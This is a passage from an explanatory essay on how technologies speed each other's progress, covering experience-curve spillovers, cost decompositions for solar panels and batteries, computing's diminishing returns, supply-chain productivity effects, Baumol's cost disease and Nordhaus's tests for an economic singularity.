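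Suppose the learning rate is 20%, so that w is 0.32, and production grows by 30% a year. Without a neighbour, cost is multiplied each year by 1.30^−0.32, or 0.919, a fall of about 8%. If a neighbour's cumulative production grows by 40% a year and x is 0.1, cost is also multiplied by 1.40^−0.1, or 0.967. Together the two factors give 0.889, so cost falls by about 11% a year.

After ten years, something that cost $100 costs $31 instead of $43. The neighbour has made progress faster, but the rate is still constant. The rate would keep rising only if the neighbour's growth kept speeding up. If that growth slowed to 10% a year, the yearly fall in cost would shrink to 9%.

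A researcher who left out the neighbour would see cost falling by 11% a year while production grew by 30%, which implies an exponent of 0.45 and a learning rate of 27%. The fit would be excellent, but the researcher would mistake the neighbour's contribution for unusually fast learning. To detect that contribution, the researcher could study a period when the two industries grew at different and changing rates, such as a strike or a war that hit only one of them. The researcher could also break the product's cost into parts and trace each saving to its source, as others have done for solar panels and batteries.

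The x of 0.1 is only an illustration. Most of the measured spillovers of production experience are between makers of the same or similar products. Studies reviewed by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found strong spillovers between memory-chip firms in different countries, but spillovers from one generation of memory chip to the next in only two of seven cases. Estimates for wartime shipyards ranged from mild to quite important, depending on the measure. An exponent linking batteries to semiconductors, for example, would probably be smaller than one linking two shipyards, because less of the experience carries over.

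Experience curves can still produce acceleration if cheaper products sell in larger numbers, because higher sales add experience, which cuts the cost again. In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on w multiplied by the price response, which is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. If this number is below 1, cost falls at a constant rate. If it is 1 or more, there is no steady rate, for the same reason as in the two-field model of spillovers. With a 20% learning rate, the price response must be above 3.1 for the number to reach 1.

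That threshold is lower when industries help each other. Suppose two identical industries each have a w of 0.32 and help each other with an x of 0.1, and that demand for each would grow by 10% a year at fixed prices. If each 1% price cut raises sales by 1%, cost falls by 7.0% a year in both, compared with 4.6% without the mutual help. Growth becomes explosive when each 1% price cut raises sales by 2.4%, rather than 3.1%. A response that strong is unusual for an established product, and it tends to weaken as a market fills up, because people who already own televisions rarely buy several more when the price halves. Computing is more likely to reach the threshold, because buyers have kept finding new uses for cheaper calculation.

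## How much of a technology's progress is borrowed: solar panels, batteries and computing

Experience curves can't separate what a product's makers learned for themselves from what they took from other industries. To do that, researchers have to break down a single product's cost part by part and trace each saving to its source. Solar panels are the best-studied case. By one estimate, other industries accounted for about a quarter of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012, and the true share is probably larger.

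### Splitting a fall in cost into causes

Suppose a panel contains 10 grams of silicon at $1 a gram, and then both the weight and the price per gram halve. The cost of the silicon falls from $10 to $2.50. Halving the weight alone would have saved $5, and so would halving the price alone. Those savings add up to $10, more than the $7.50 actually saved, so we can't credit each cause with what it would have saved by itself.

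Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, use a formula whose shares add up to almost exactly the right total. If a part of the cost is a product of several factors, the saving due to one factor is

saving = (C₁ − C₂) / ln(C₁/C₂) · ln(x₁/x₂)

C₁ and C₂ are that part of the cost before and after, and x₁ and x₂ are the factor before and after. In the example, weight and price each account for $3.75.

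A finished solar panel cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. Kavlak and colleagues split the cost into silicon, other materials, and costs that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour and electricity. Between 1980 and 2001, the silicon part fell from $10.88 to $0.56 a watt, while the price of purified silicon fell from $126 to $36 a kilogram. By their formula, about $4.40 of the saving on silicon came from its lower price and the rest from other changes, such as thinner slices.

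Some factors, such as efficiency, affect every part of a solar module's cost per watt. The average module turned 8% of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 15.2% in 2012, which spread the other costs over nearly twice as much power.

| Cause of the fall in cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
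| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers (the slices of silicon that become cells) | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these causes by the kind of effort behind them. They credited research and development with 59% of the fall, economies of scale with 22%, and learning by doing, in the narrow sense of getting better at routine work, with only 7%. The 7% figure fits badly with the usual explanation of experience curves, but it depends on judgement, since factory workers may have contributed to some of the savings credited to research and development.

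### What solar took from other industries

Kavlak and colleagues estimated the borrowed share by adding up the effects of cheaper silicon, larger wafers and other factory costs. The first two owed much to chipmakers, and the third includes machinery that other industries developed. They describe the total, 23% of the fall in cost, as a rough upper bound. However, the third item raised costs over the whole period, and leaving it out would increase the share to 27%.

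Even the 27% figure leaves out some important borrowing. In the 1980s, solar firms began to cut silicon with wire saws, which came from outside the industry and wasted much less silicon than older saws. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wire saws would have cut the 1980 cost of a module from $29 to $24 a watt, with 88% of the saving coming from lower silicon use. The 2018 study attributed all savings in silicon use to solar's own research. If we count them as borrowed, the total rises from 23% to about 38%.

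Chipmakers also developed ways to grow purer crystals and to coat cells, both of which raise efficiency. Adding all the efficiency gains would raise the total to about 60%. That is certainly too high, because solar laboratories did much of the work themselves, but 23% is not really an upper bound.

These shares give a rough idea of how much borrowing sped up solar's progress. Module costs fell by 9.8% a year from 1980 to 2012. If we remove 23% of the fall (on a logarithmic scale), the rate drops to 7.6% a year, and a module in 2012 costs about $2.30 a watt instead of $1.08. If we remove 38%, the rate drops to 6.2%. So borrowing probably added between two and four percentage points a year for three decades. This calculation overstates the effect because it assumes that solar firms would have found no substitutes for what they borrowed, but it also understates it because it ignores the chance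 that the industry would have stayed tiny without cheap silicon from chipmakers.

The fall in solar costs also sped up, from 8.9% a year before 2001 to 11.4% a year afterwards. Borrowing can't explain the change, since its share of progress by the 2018 method was about 23% in both periods. The typical factory grew from 13 megawatts of modules a year to 1,000. Without the savings from larger factories, the yearly fall in costs would have slowed from 8.2% to 7.4%. An industry can get such savings only while its factories can still grow.

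### The cost of adapting borrowed tools

The 2025 study lists 81 innovations that have lowered the cost of solar power since 1970. About half affected modules, and the rest affected the other costs of a rooftop system, such as mounting frames, wiring, permits and the inverter that converts a panel's current for home use. Kavlak and colleagues searched papers and traced patent citations back to find the industry that first used each innovation commercially. Many came from semiconductors and electronics, and others from metallurgy, glass, construction, and oil and gas. Cities, states and professional associations developed several installation improvements, including faster permits.

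In MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025), Jessika Trancik, the study's senior author, says that "this network of knowledge is what makes these technologies improve". The study is good evidence that the network exists. But Kavlak and colleagues write that their data can't show how important spillovers were to solar's falling cost. They also draw no conclusions from the number of innovations, because one entry may be a single device and another may be decades of work on crystal growing. A complete account would also have to trace every input back to its raw materials, since the glassmakers and chipmakers who helped solar also borrowed from others.

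Most of the borrowed tools did not work for solar straight away. Printing metal contacts onto cells came from makers of electronic circuits, but most of their silver pastes didn't suit a silicon surface, so solar researchers had to develop new ones. Makers of optical equipment already had anti-reflective coatings for glass, but solar panels needed coatings that could survive years of weather. Wire saws at first produced thin wafers that were hard to handle, and their wire and slurry cost more than the supplies for older saws until the mid-1990s. It therefore took about a decade to get the full benefit of a borrowed idea.

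This fits the evidence that firms absorb outside knowledge only if they invest in research of their own. It also makes borrowed progress harder to separate from home-grown progress, because the borrowed idea and solar's own research would each have been worth little without the other. Kavlak and colleagues argue that government support for solar was critical because it paid for much of this adaptation.

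### Batteries and the boundary between fields

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, used the same method on small cylindrical battery cells of a standard size. They estimate that the cost per kilowatt-hour of storage fell from about $810 in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s. The largest cause, at 38% of the decline, was that manufacturers packed more charge into each cell. Cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode) contributed 18%, and lower non-material costs, such as labour and equipment, contributed 14%.

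Research and development accounted for 54% of the fall in cost, economies of scale for nearly 30% and learning by doing for 2%. Chemistry and materials science accounted for over nine tenths of the research contribution, or about half of the total fall. The starting cost is uncertain because data for the 1990s are sparse and the average selling price then, $2,140, was far above the estimated cost.

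Ziegler and colleagues did not estimate the share of progress that was borrowed, which would be hard to do. If a university chemist invents a better cathode, we could count the invention as battery research or as a spillover from chemistry. Under the first choice, batteries borrowed little of their progress, and under the second they may have borrowed about half. Patent classes raise the same difficulty, and defining a field narrowly makes more of its progress look borrowed.

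Cost per kilowatt-hour also leaves out part of the progress. A phone or car maker will pay more for a battery that stores the same energy in less space. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020) finds that estimated rates of improvement rise considerably when the measure includes energy density, the energy a battery stores for its size or weight. If cost per kilowatt-hour fell by 10% a year and energy density rose by 5%, cost divided by energy density would fall by about 14% a year.

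Patents offer a way to test borrowing without splitting costs. Nemet (2012), in *Inter-technology knowledge spillovers for energy technologies*, studied US patents granted from 1976 to 2006 and found that energy patents citing work in other fields later received more citations themselves, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that later inventors find borrowed ideas especially useful. But a patent that combines two fields also has two groups of inventors who might cite it, and the best engineers may be the ones who read most widely. So the result is stronger evidence that good patents tend to borrow than that borrowing made them better.

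### Computing as the lender

Nearly every field now uses computers, so spillovers from computing should be the easiest to see. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how performance rose with the amount of computing in three practical fields and two games. They measured performance in weather forecasting by the average error in the US government's temperature forecasts, and in oil exploration by the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that struck oil or gas. For protein folding, where researchers predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, they used scores from an international contest, with 100 for a perfect match. For chess and Go, they used the players' ratings.

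| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation that computing explains | Data points | Yearly growth in computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 | 70% |
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 | 38% |
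| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 | 95% |

The shares in the third column overstate how much of the progress was borrowed. The computing behind US weather forecasts grew so steadily that a straight line on a logarithmic chart accounts for 98% of its variation. The calendar year would therefore predict forecast errors almost as well as computing does, and so would anything else that improved steadily, such as satellites or the equations in the models.

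Computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but better software must have contributed far more than the remaining 12%. Thompson and colleagues also cite a test which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 processor would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power to do so several years later.

The figures for proteins and oil are even less reliable. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract the amount of computing from only five. Two of those describe versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, which brought new methods as well as more computing. For oil, they planned to study four companies, but the data for three were too sparse or unreliable. They also estimate that BP's success rate for a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points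 a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing grew by 70% a year, which would have added only about 10 points a year to the success rate. The two estimates imply that the rate fell by 4 points a year for about two decades, which is hard to believe.

Thompson and colleagues' better argument for cause and effect comes from engineers' experiments. Before the US weather service buys a faster computer, its forecasters run the model for longer than a real forecast would allow, to see whether the extra calculation improves the result. The findings help decide whether the agency gets the money.

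Only part of the benefit from the extra computing was a spillover from better chips, because users also spent more. In all five fields, there were long periods when the cost of the machines rose by orders of magnitude.

### Exponential input, linear output

In all five fields, each *tenfold* increase in computing bought about the same fixed gain:

performance = a + b · log₁₀(computing)

The reason is clearest in chess. If a player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking one turn further ahead takes ten times as much computing. Looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and six turns means a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the width of the blocks takes about eight times the computing.

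The error in the weather service's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The service's computing grew 51% a year, or tenfold about every five and a half years, and each tenfold rise cut the error by a third of a degree. If both trends continued, halving the error again would take about 30,000 times the computing and another 25 years.

This matters for the convergence thesis because steady exponential growth in one field may produce only a fixed yearly gain in another. Suppose a technology scores 100 and gains 10 points each time computing grows tenfold, which happens every five years. The score reaches 110 after five years and 200 after fifty. The gain is 10% in the first five years but only 5% in the last five, and it keeps shrinking. For the technology to keep gaining 10% every five years, computing's growth would have to accelerate, from 10-fold in the first five-year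 period to 13-fold in the second and about 230-fold in the tenth.

A feedback loop that runs through such a link weakens over time. Suppose a rise in the borrower's score makes computing research more productive, and β, the measure of diminishing returns in computing, is 0.5. Each tenfold rise in computing then makes the next improvement 3.2 times as hard to find. One tenfold rise might lift the borrower's score from 100 to 110, and a later one from 190 to 200, so the help it returns grows by a smaller percentage each time while the difficulty keeps multiplying by 3.2. However strong the return link is, computing progress eventually slows unless research effort also grows.

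Thompson and colleagues also fitted a version in which performance is computing raised to a fixed power, and estimated exponents from 0.02 for week-ahead weather forecasts to 0.11 for drilling. An exponent of 0.11 means that 1% more computing improves performance by 0.11%, so the exponent works like the spillover strength s in the two-field model. For a loop to pass the threshold of 1, the return link would need a strength of at least 9 in drilling and 50 in week-ahead forecasting. A strength of 50 means that each extra percentage point of growth in forecast accuracy would have to add 50 points to computing's growth.

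But these exponents depend on the choice of measure. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since a lead of 400 points means ten times better odds of winning. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four. Measured in odds, the exponent is 0.6 instead of 0.05, and a return link of 1.7 would be enough. The linear result in chess and Go is therefore partly due to the rating scale.

The other measures also have limits. A forecast error can't fall below zero, and neither a drilling success rate nor a protein score can exceed 100. If better computing raises the success rate from 50% to 93%, an oil company needs 1.08 wells for each discovery instead of 2, which cuts its drilling bill by almost half. Even a perfect success rate would then save only another 0.08 wells per discovery. The value of a better score to a firm or a patient may not rise linearly either, because a prediction good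 enough to replace a laboratory experiment is worth far more than one that falls just short. The evidence for linear output is therefore strong for the scores but much weaker for their value.

### Whether the borrowers paid anything back

Solar panels and computer chips are the best place to look for a return spillover, from the technology that borrowed to the one it borrowed from, because solar firms eventually bought much more silicon than chipmakers did. Before 2000, chipmakers used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon, and solar firms made do with wafers that chipmakers had rejected. Solar demand overtook chipmakers' demand around 2006, and by 2012 solar cells used about 90% of the supply.

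Solar's growth at first hurt chipmakers, because silicon ran short from 2005 to 2008 and its price surged for both industries. Producers responded by building much more capacity, and by 2012 the price was $26 a kilogram, down from $36 in 2001. Kavlak and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to economies of scale. Like Rosenberg's toolmakers, silicon producers served several industries, so one industry's growth could lower the price for another.

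This probably did very little for chips. The standard wafer for advanced chips weighs about 130 grams, so its silicon would have cost a little over $3 at the 2012 price, and several times that in the purer grade that chips need. A finished wafer of advanced chips sells for thousands of dollars, so even free silicon would barely have changed its cost. The spillover from solar to chips through this route must therefore be close to zero, and so must the product of the two spillover strengths.

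Chipmakers may instead have benefited from solar firms' knowledge. Kavlak and colleagues suggest in the 2025 study that innovations adapted by solar firms may have led to others elsewhere, but they leave the question to future work. Noailly and Shestalova (2013) used patent citations from 17 European countries to trace which fields draw on solar and energy-storage inventions, but citations can't show whether chips improved faster as a result.

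Industries that use computing have contributed to its progress mostly by buying it. ExxonMobil's computers were about 330,000 times as powerful in 2019 as in 1998, and each of the four oil companies that Thompson and colleagues considered owned a supercomputer more powerful than the one the US weather service used for the whole country. Purchases like these help pay for research on the next generation of chips, which creates a feedback loop. But a company that finds more oil does not need ten times as many chips the next year unless the extra computing keeps paying for itself. If each tenfold increase in computing brings the same gain, the increases eventually stop paying for themselves, unless chips get cheaper as fast as the company's needs grow.

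## How productivity gains pass between industries, and how slow industries hold back fast ones

When purified silicon became cheaper, solar firms gained from other people's progress without having to learn anything. Most industries gain this way every year, because they buy goods from suppliers whose productivity is rising. Relying on suppliers also holds them back when an important one stops improving.

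### Gains that arrive with the goods

Suppose a carmaker spends 60% of its costs on parts and 40% on labour. Its own productivity rises by 1% a year, and parts become 3% cheaper. The cost of a car then falls by 1 + 0.6 × 3, or 2.8% a year, and most of the fall comes from the suppliers. If we measure every price against wages, the general rule is

fall in an industry's price = its own productivity growth + the sum of (share of costs × fall in price) for everything it buys

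*How production networks amplify economic growth* (McNerney, Savoie and colleagues, 2018) applied this rule to 35 industries in each of 40 countries from 1995 to 2009. On average, an industry's own improvement cut its price by 1.06% a year, and cheaper inputs cut it by another 1.65%. Cheaper inputs made the larger contribution in 64% of the 1,400 cases. Chinese makers of electrical and optical equipment, for example, cut their prices by about 10% a year, and 6.2 percentage points of that came from cheaper inputs.

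The split between an industry's own productivity gains and those it inherits from other industries depends on how finely statisticians divide the economy. If they counted carmakers and parts makers as one industry, the parts makers' gains would become that industry's own. The typical industry inherited most of its gains, but industries' own gains varied more than inherited ones, so they explain more of the gap between fast and slow industries.

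An industry inherits more productivity gains from its suppliers when its supply chain is longer. McNerney and colleagues measure this length with the output multiplier, which is 1 plus the multipliers of the industry's suppliers, each weighted by its share of the industry's costs. An industry that pays only for labour has a multiplier of 1. If every industry spent half its costs on other industries' goods, every multiplier would be 2, because 2 = 1 + 0.5 × 2. A 1% rise in productivity in every industry would then cut every price by 2%.

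Prices fell faster in industries with long chains. Each extra unit of the multiplier went with a yearly fall 1.6 percentage points larger, compared with the 1.0 the model predicts, because industries with long chains also tended to improve their own productivity faster. Countries with long chains in 1995 also grew faster over the next 14 years, with a correlation of 0.53 between a country's average multiplier and its growth in output per hour. The Harvard Growth Lab article *New study finds economic progress is aided by longer supply chains* attributes close to half of China's recent growth to deeper supply chains. That figure needs some caution because countries with longer chains also had faster productivity growth within their industries, which the model doesn't explain. McNerney and colleagues suggest that heavy investment may have caused both the longer chains and the faster productivity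 growth.

Purchases form feedback loops too. Steelmakers buy machines and machine builders buy steel, so part of a productivity gain in either industry comes back to it. The rounds add up as they do in the model of mutual spillovers, with a cost share in place of s. But a cost share can't reach 1 as long as industries pay for any labour, so the loop through purchases multiplies growth by a finite factor and can't make it explosive alone. That factor can rise or fall with the mix of industries. Manufacturers tend to have longer production chains than service firms, so McNerney and colleagues expect growth to speed up as a country industrialises and to slow down as it moves into services.

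### When a slow input sets the pace

The carmaker's sum assumes that cost shares stay the same. Over large changes, buyers shift their spending, and the outcome depends on how easily they can replace one input with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers increase the amount they use of it, relative to the other, by σ%. The standard formula for two equally important inputs is

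Y = (½ · X₁^ρ + ½ · X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and X₁ and X₂ are the effective amounts of the inputs. All three start at 1. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = √(X₁ · X₂).

Suppose X₁ improves 100-fold and X₂ does not improve. If the inputs substitute easily (σ = 2), ρ is 0.5 and output is (½ · 10 + ½ · 1)², or about 30. If σ is 1, output is √100, or 10. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ · 0.01 + ½ · 1), or about 1.98.

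| Elasticity of substitution | Output after X₁ improves 100-fold | Output after a second 100-fold gain | Share of spending that goes to X₁ after the first gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 91% |

The research project in the opening section, half computing and half laboratory work, is exactly the case where σ is 0.5.

The elasticity also determines the long-run growth rate. Suppose X₁ grows by 10% a year and X₂ by 1%. Output grows by 5.5% a year at first, whatever the elasticity. After 50 years, it grows by 1.1% a year if σ is 0.5, by 5.5% if σ is 1 and by 9.1% if σ is 2. However easily the inputs substitute for each other, output never grows faster than 10% a year, so easy substitution alone does not produce explosive growth.

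When σ is below 1, people spend a rising share of their money on whatever improves slowly, and the economy's growth rate moves towards that of its slowest parts. William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for it in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost some of their share of spending, as they should if σ is below 1, but the shift was so small that it slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

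David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi found a larger drag when they allowed for the links between industries. They estimated in 2019 that the shift towards slow industries had reduced US productivity growth by about 20 percentage points in total between 1948 and 2014, or roughly 0.3 points a year. That is a substantial loss for an economy whose productivity has lately grown by about 1% a year. The loss is still far from the extreme case in the table, because most of the economy never had an input that improved 100-fold while the rest stood still. AI might be such an input. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume weak links of this kind when they project AI's effect on growth.

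### Uneven progress among suppliers

An input that improves slowly may reduce productivity growth by more than the formula implies if it also holds back invention in the industries that use it, as poor batteries did with electric cars. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) argue that such uneven progress explains much of the slowdown in American productivity growth. The slowdown has puzzled economists because patenting in electronics and information technology boomed at the same time.

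They tested the idea on 462 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. For each industry and five-year period, they calculated the average productivity growth of its suppliers and the variance, which measures how much that growth differed between suppliers. If an industry buys equally from two suppliers whose productivity grew by 3% each, the average is 3% and the variance is zero. If one supplier's productivity grew by 6% and the other's not at all, the average is still 3% but the variance is positive. Productivity grew faster in industries whose suppliers had faster average growth, as we would expect from the carmaker example. Among industries with the same average, productivity grew more slowly in those whose suppliers' growth was more unequal. Doubling the variance was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less productivity growth.

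Productivity growth also became more unequal across manufacturing industries. Its variance was about 0.002 before the mid-1970s and later rose to about 0.006, mostly because computers and electronics pulled ahead. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level. They list pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals, printed circuit assembly and turbine generators among the main bottlenecks. The industries held back most by uneven progress among their suppliers included medical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves.

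The fitted equation does not mean that fast suppliers are bad for their customers. In the version without a separate trend for each industry, the effect of a little more growth in one supplier is proportional to

0.81 − 1.49 · d

where d is how far that supplier's five-year growth exceeds the average for all the customer's suppliers. The effect stays positive until the supplier is 54 percentage points ahead, which takes a lead of about 9% a year. Beyond that point the equation implies that further progress hurts customers. Acemoglu and colleagues' own theory rules this out, since a better input always helps in their model and unequal progress just helps less than equal progress would. The straight-line estimate is therefore least reliable for computers, the industry that matters most to the result.

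Shared booms and slumps could have produced the pattern, as in the patent studies. To check, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted American suppliers' growth from the growth of the same industries in France, Germany and Britain, and the estimate barely changed (−0.90 compared with −0.88). They also found no link between slower growth in one period and unequal growth among suppliers in the next, which might have appeared if a slow-moving trend were behind both. Similarly, firms that drew on fields with unequal rates of patenting tended to patent less themselves.

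The most damaging reply is Fernald and Piga's *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* (2023), which repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries and got the opposite result. Unequal progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. Fernald and Piga also point out that the manufacturing dataset looks very different from others. Most economists think American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s, but Acemoglu and colleagues' weakest decade, 1997 to 2007, falls mostly within the speed-up. The reversal doesn't refute the theory, because data on broad industries may hide the narrow bottlenecks that matter, but an effect that changes sign with the dataset isn't yet strong evidence.

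Slow industries might also catch up by borrowing knowledge from fast ones. Huang's *Technology Network, Innovation and Growth* uses patent citations to build a model in which all fields that are linked, even indirectly, end up growing at the same rate. On average, 39% of a field's citations go to other fields, and the share is at least 17% in each of the 37 fields. If productivity behaved like Huang's patents, bottlenecks would slowly disappear. But the growing inequality in manufacturing and the widely varying rates of improvement in cost records suggest that slow industries catch up very slowly or that patents are a poor guide to whether they do.

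### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which rapid progress in information technology spreads through the economy and growth rises sharply. His theory depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar equipment. If this elasticity is above 1, information capital earns a growing share of income, until output is almost proportional to the amount and quality of capital. People make capital out of output, so more output leads to more capital, which raises output again. Because the quality of the capital also keeps improving, growth accelerates.

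In a simulation with a fixed workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25, growth took off after about 70 years. The growth rate in this model eventually rises exponentially, so it has no upper limit but stays finite at every date. With σ below 1, growth in output per person falls to zero however quickly computers improve.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the theory and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

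| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour substitute easily (σ above 1) | σ is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
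| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Up, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Official statistics miss fast productivity growth outside information technology | No broad sign of it | Negative |

He then estimated how long the two positive trends would take to reach the levels at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. Capital's share of income would have to rise from about 40% to 80%, which would take until about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the required level.

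These dates assume that the trends continue in a straight line, although the theory predicts they will speed up. They are better evidence that no singularity was close in 2015 than of when one might arrive. *Are we approaching the singularity*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that two kinds of evidence in the paper count against a singularity soon. The commenter would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% on economic grounds alone, but adds that even a singularity a century away would be among the most important facts about the future.

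Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now runs an updated version of the tests with 12 indicators. As of July 2026, it found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six indicators were neutral, including growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity, which were all close to their usual levels. Four gave mild support for a transformation. The remaining two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong support.

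A "strong" rating is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010. A series that was already rising steadily before modern AI can score as strong just by continuing to rise, and the lab's notes describe both strong indicators that way. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test comparing capital with output, because it expects output to grow faster than capital in an AI-driven boom, the opposite of what Nordhaus assumed.

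One of the lab's new indicators measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up as income for the owners of capital, counting the whole supply chain. If the share reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour, and the limit on the loop between industries through purchases would disappear. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

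The elasticity itself may change as automation spreads. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that AI systems can learn from. When substitution is hard, people and machines put more effort into the slow tasks, which produces more data on them, and machines gradually take them over. In this model, growth becomes infinite in finite time even if tasks are poor substitutes, provided that people keep investing in capital. Before that, a well-connected core of industries may automate quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere, because data from the core is of little use in other industries. Without investment, the share of tasks that people do shrinks only slowly. The model shows that a bottleneck need not be permanent, but the timing depends on how quickly data from one task improves machines at another, which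 the paper does not estimate.

### Steam, electricity and computers

Earlier technologies give evidence of how long such changes take. Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because many industries use them, they keep improving, and they lead their users to invent more. If any technologies could speed up the whole economy, these should have.

Economists estimate how much a technology adds to growth as they do for any other capital. They multiply the share of national income that its machines earn by the growth in those machines per hour worked. If computers and software earn 5% of national income and their quantity per hour grows by 12% a year, they add 0.6 percentage points to growth in output per hour. Economists then add the productivity gains made in producing the machines. A new technology's income share starts near zero, so even large improvements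 add almost nothing at first.

Steam power was slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that it added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year in the 1850s and 1860s, roughly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. By then engineers had developed high-pressure engines, which used much less coal.

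Power stations opened in American cities in the early 1880s, but it took about four decades, until around 1920, for factories to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. The historian Paul David credited electrification with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s.

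Computers had a larger effect, but it did not last. American output per hour grew by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, roughly twice as fast as in the two decades before or the eight years after. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that information technology contributed about 0.8 percentage points a year to this growth before the boom, 1.5 during it and 0.6 afterwards.

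Nine years of growth at an extra 1.5 points a year raises output per hour by about 14%. That looks like a large one-time gain, in which case we would expect growth to return to its old rate once firms had reorganised around the new machines. To keep adding as much to growth, computers must either take a rising share of spending or keep improving at the same pace. Nordhaus found that information-processing equipment had become a smaller part of the capital stock in the latest years of his data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that its share of business equipment has only recently returned to its early-2000s level.

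Economists disagree about when the boom ended. John Fernald argued that productivity growth slowed before the 2008 recession, which would rule out the recession as the cause. Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald's Calculations than He Does* (2014) proposes a small slowdown from the mid-2000s, as the computer revolution faded, and a much larger one with the financial crisis. If the second account is right, technology explains less of the slowdown, which is then weaker evidence that the gains from computing had run out.

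Many economists think that the gains from new technologies are delayed rather than small. Firms have to retrain workers, redesign jobs and write software before a new machine pays off, as the electrified factories show. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this work also distorts the statistics, making measured productivity follow a J-shaped curve. Suppose a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from making goods to redesigning the way it works. Its measured output falls by about 5% and its productivity seems to drop, because the new design isn't counted as output. Years later the design raises output, and productivity seems to jump because the statistics omitted the investment.

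This explanation and the bottleneck explanation both predict a recovery, but under different conditions. If missing investment caused the delay, productivity should rise once firms have adapted, even if their suppliers remain as unequal as before. If bottlenecks caused it, firms that have adapted will still have to wait for better batteries or chemicals. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson predict a rapid takeoff in productivity if the lagging industries catch up, a prediction they call "strong—perhaps even rash", according to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*.

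AI might break the historical pattern. Nordhaus points out that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas a sufficiently capable AI would replace the intelligence behind it. When an airline goes from two pilots per plane to one, output per pilot doubles, and when it goes from one to none, the limit on output per pilot disappears. Earlier technologies are therefore a good guide to AI while people still do an essential part of the work, but a much weaker one after that.

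The record for the US economy as a whole counts against steady acceleration. According to Nordhaus's estimates, American productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970. Computing improved enormously during that slowdown. If technologies had been speeding each other up strongly enough to matter for the whole economy, productivity growth should have risen.

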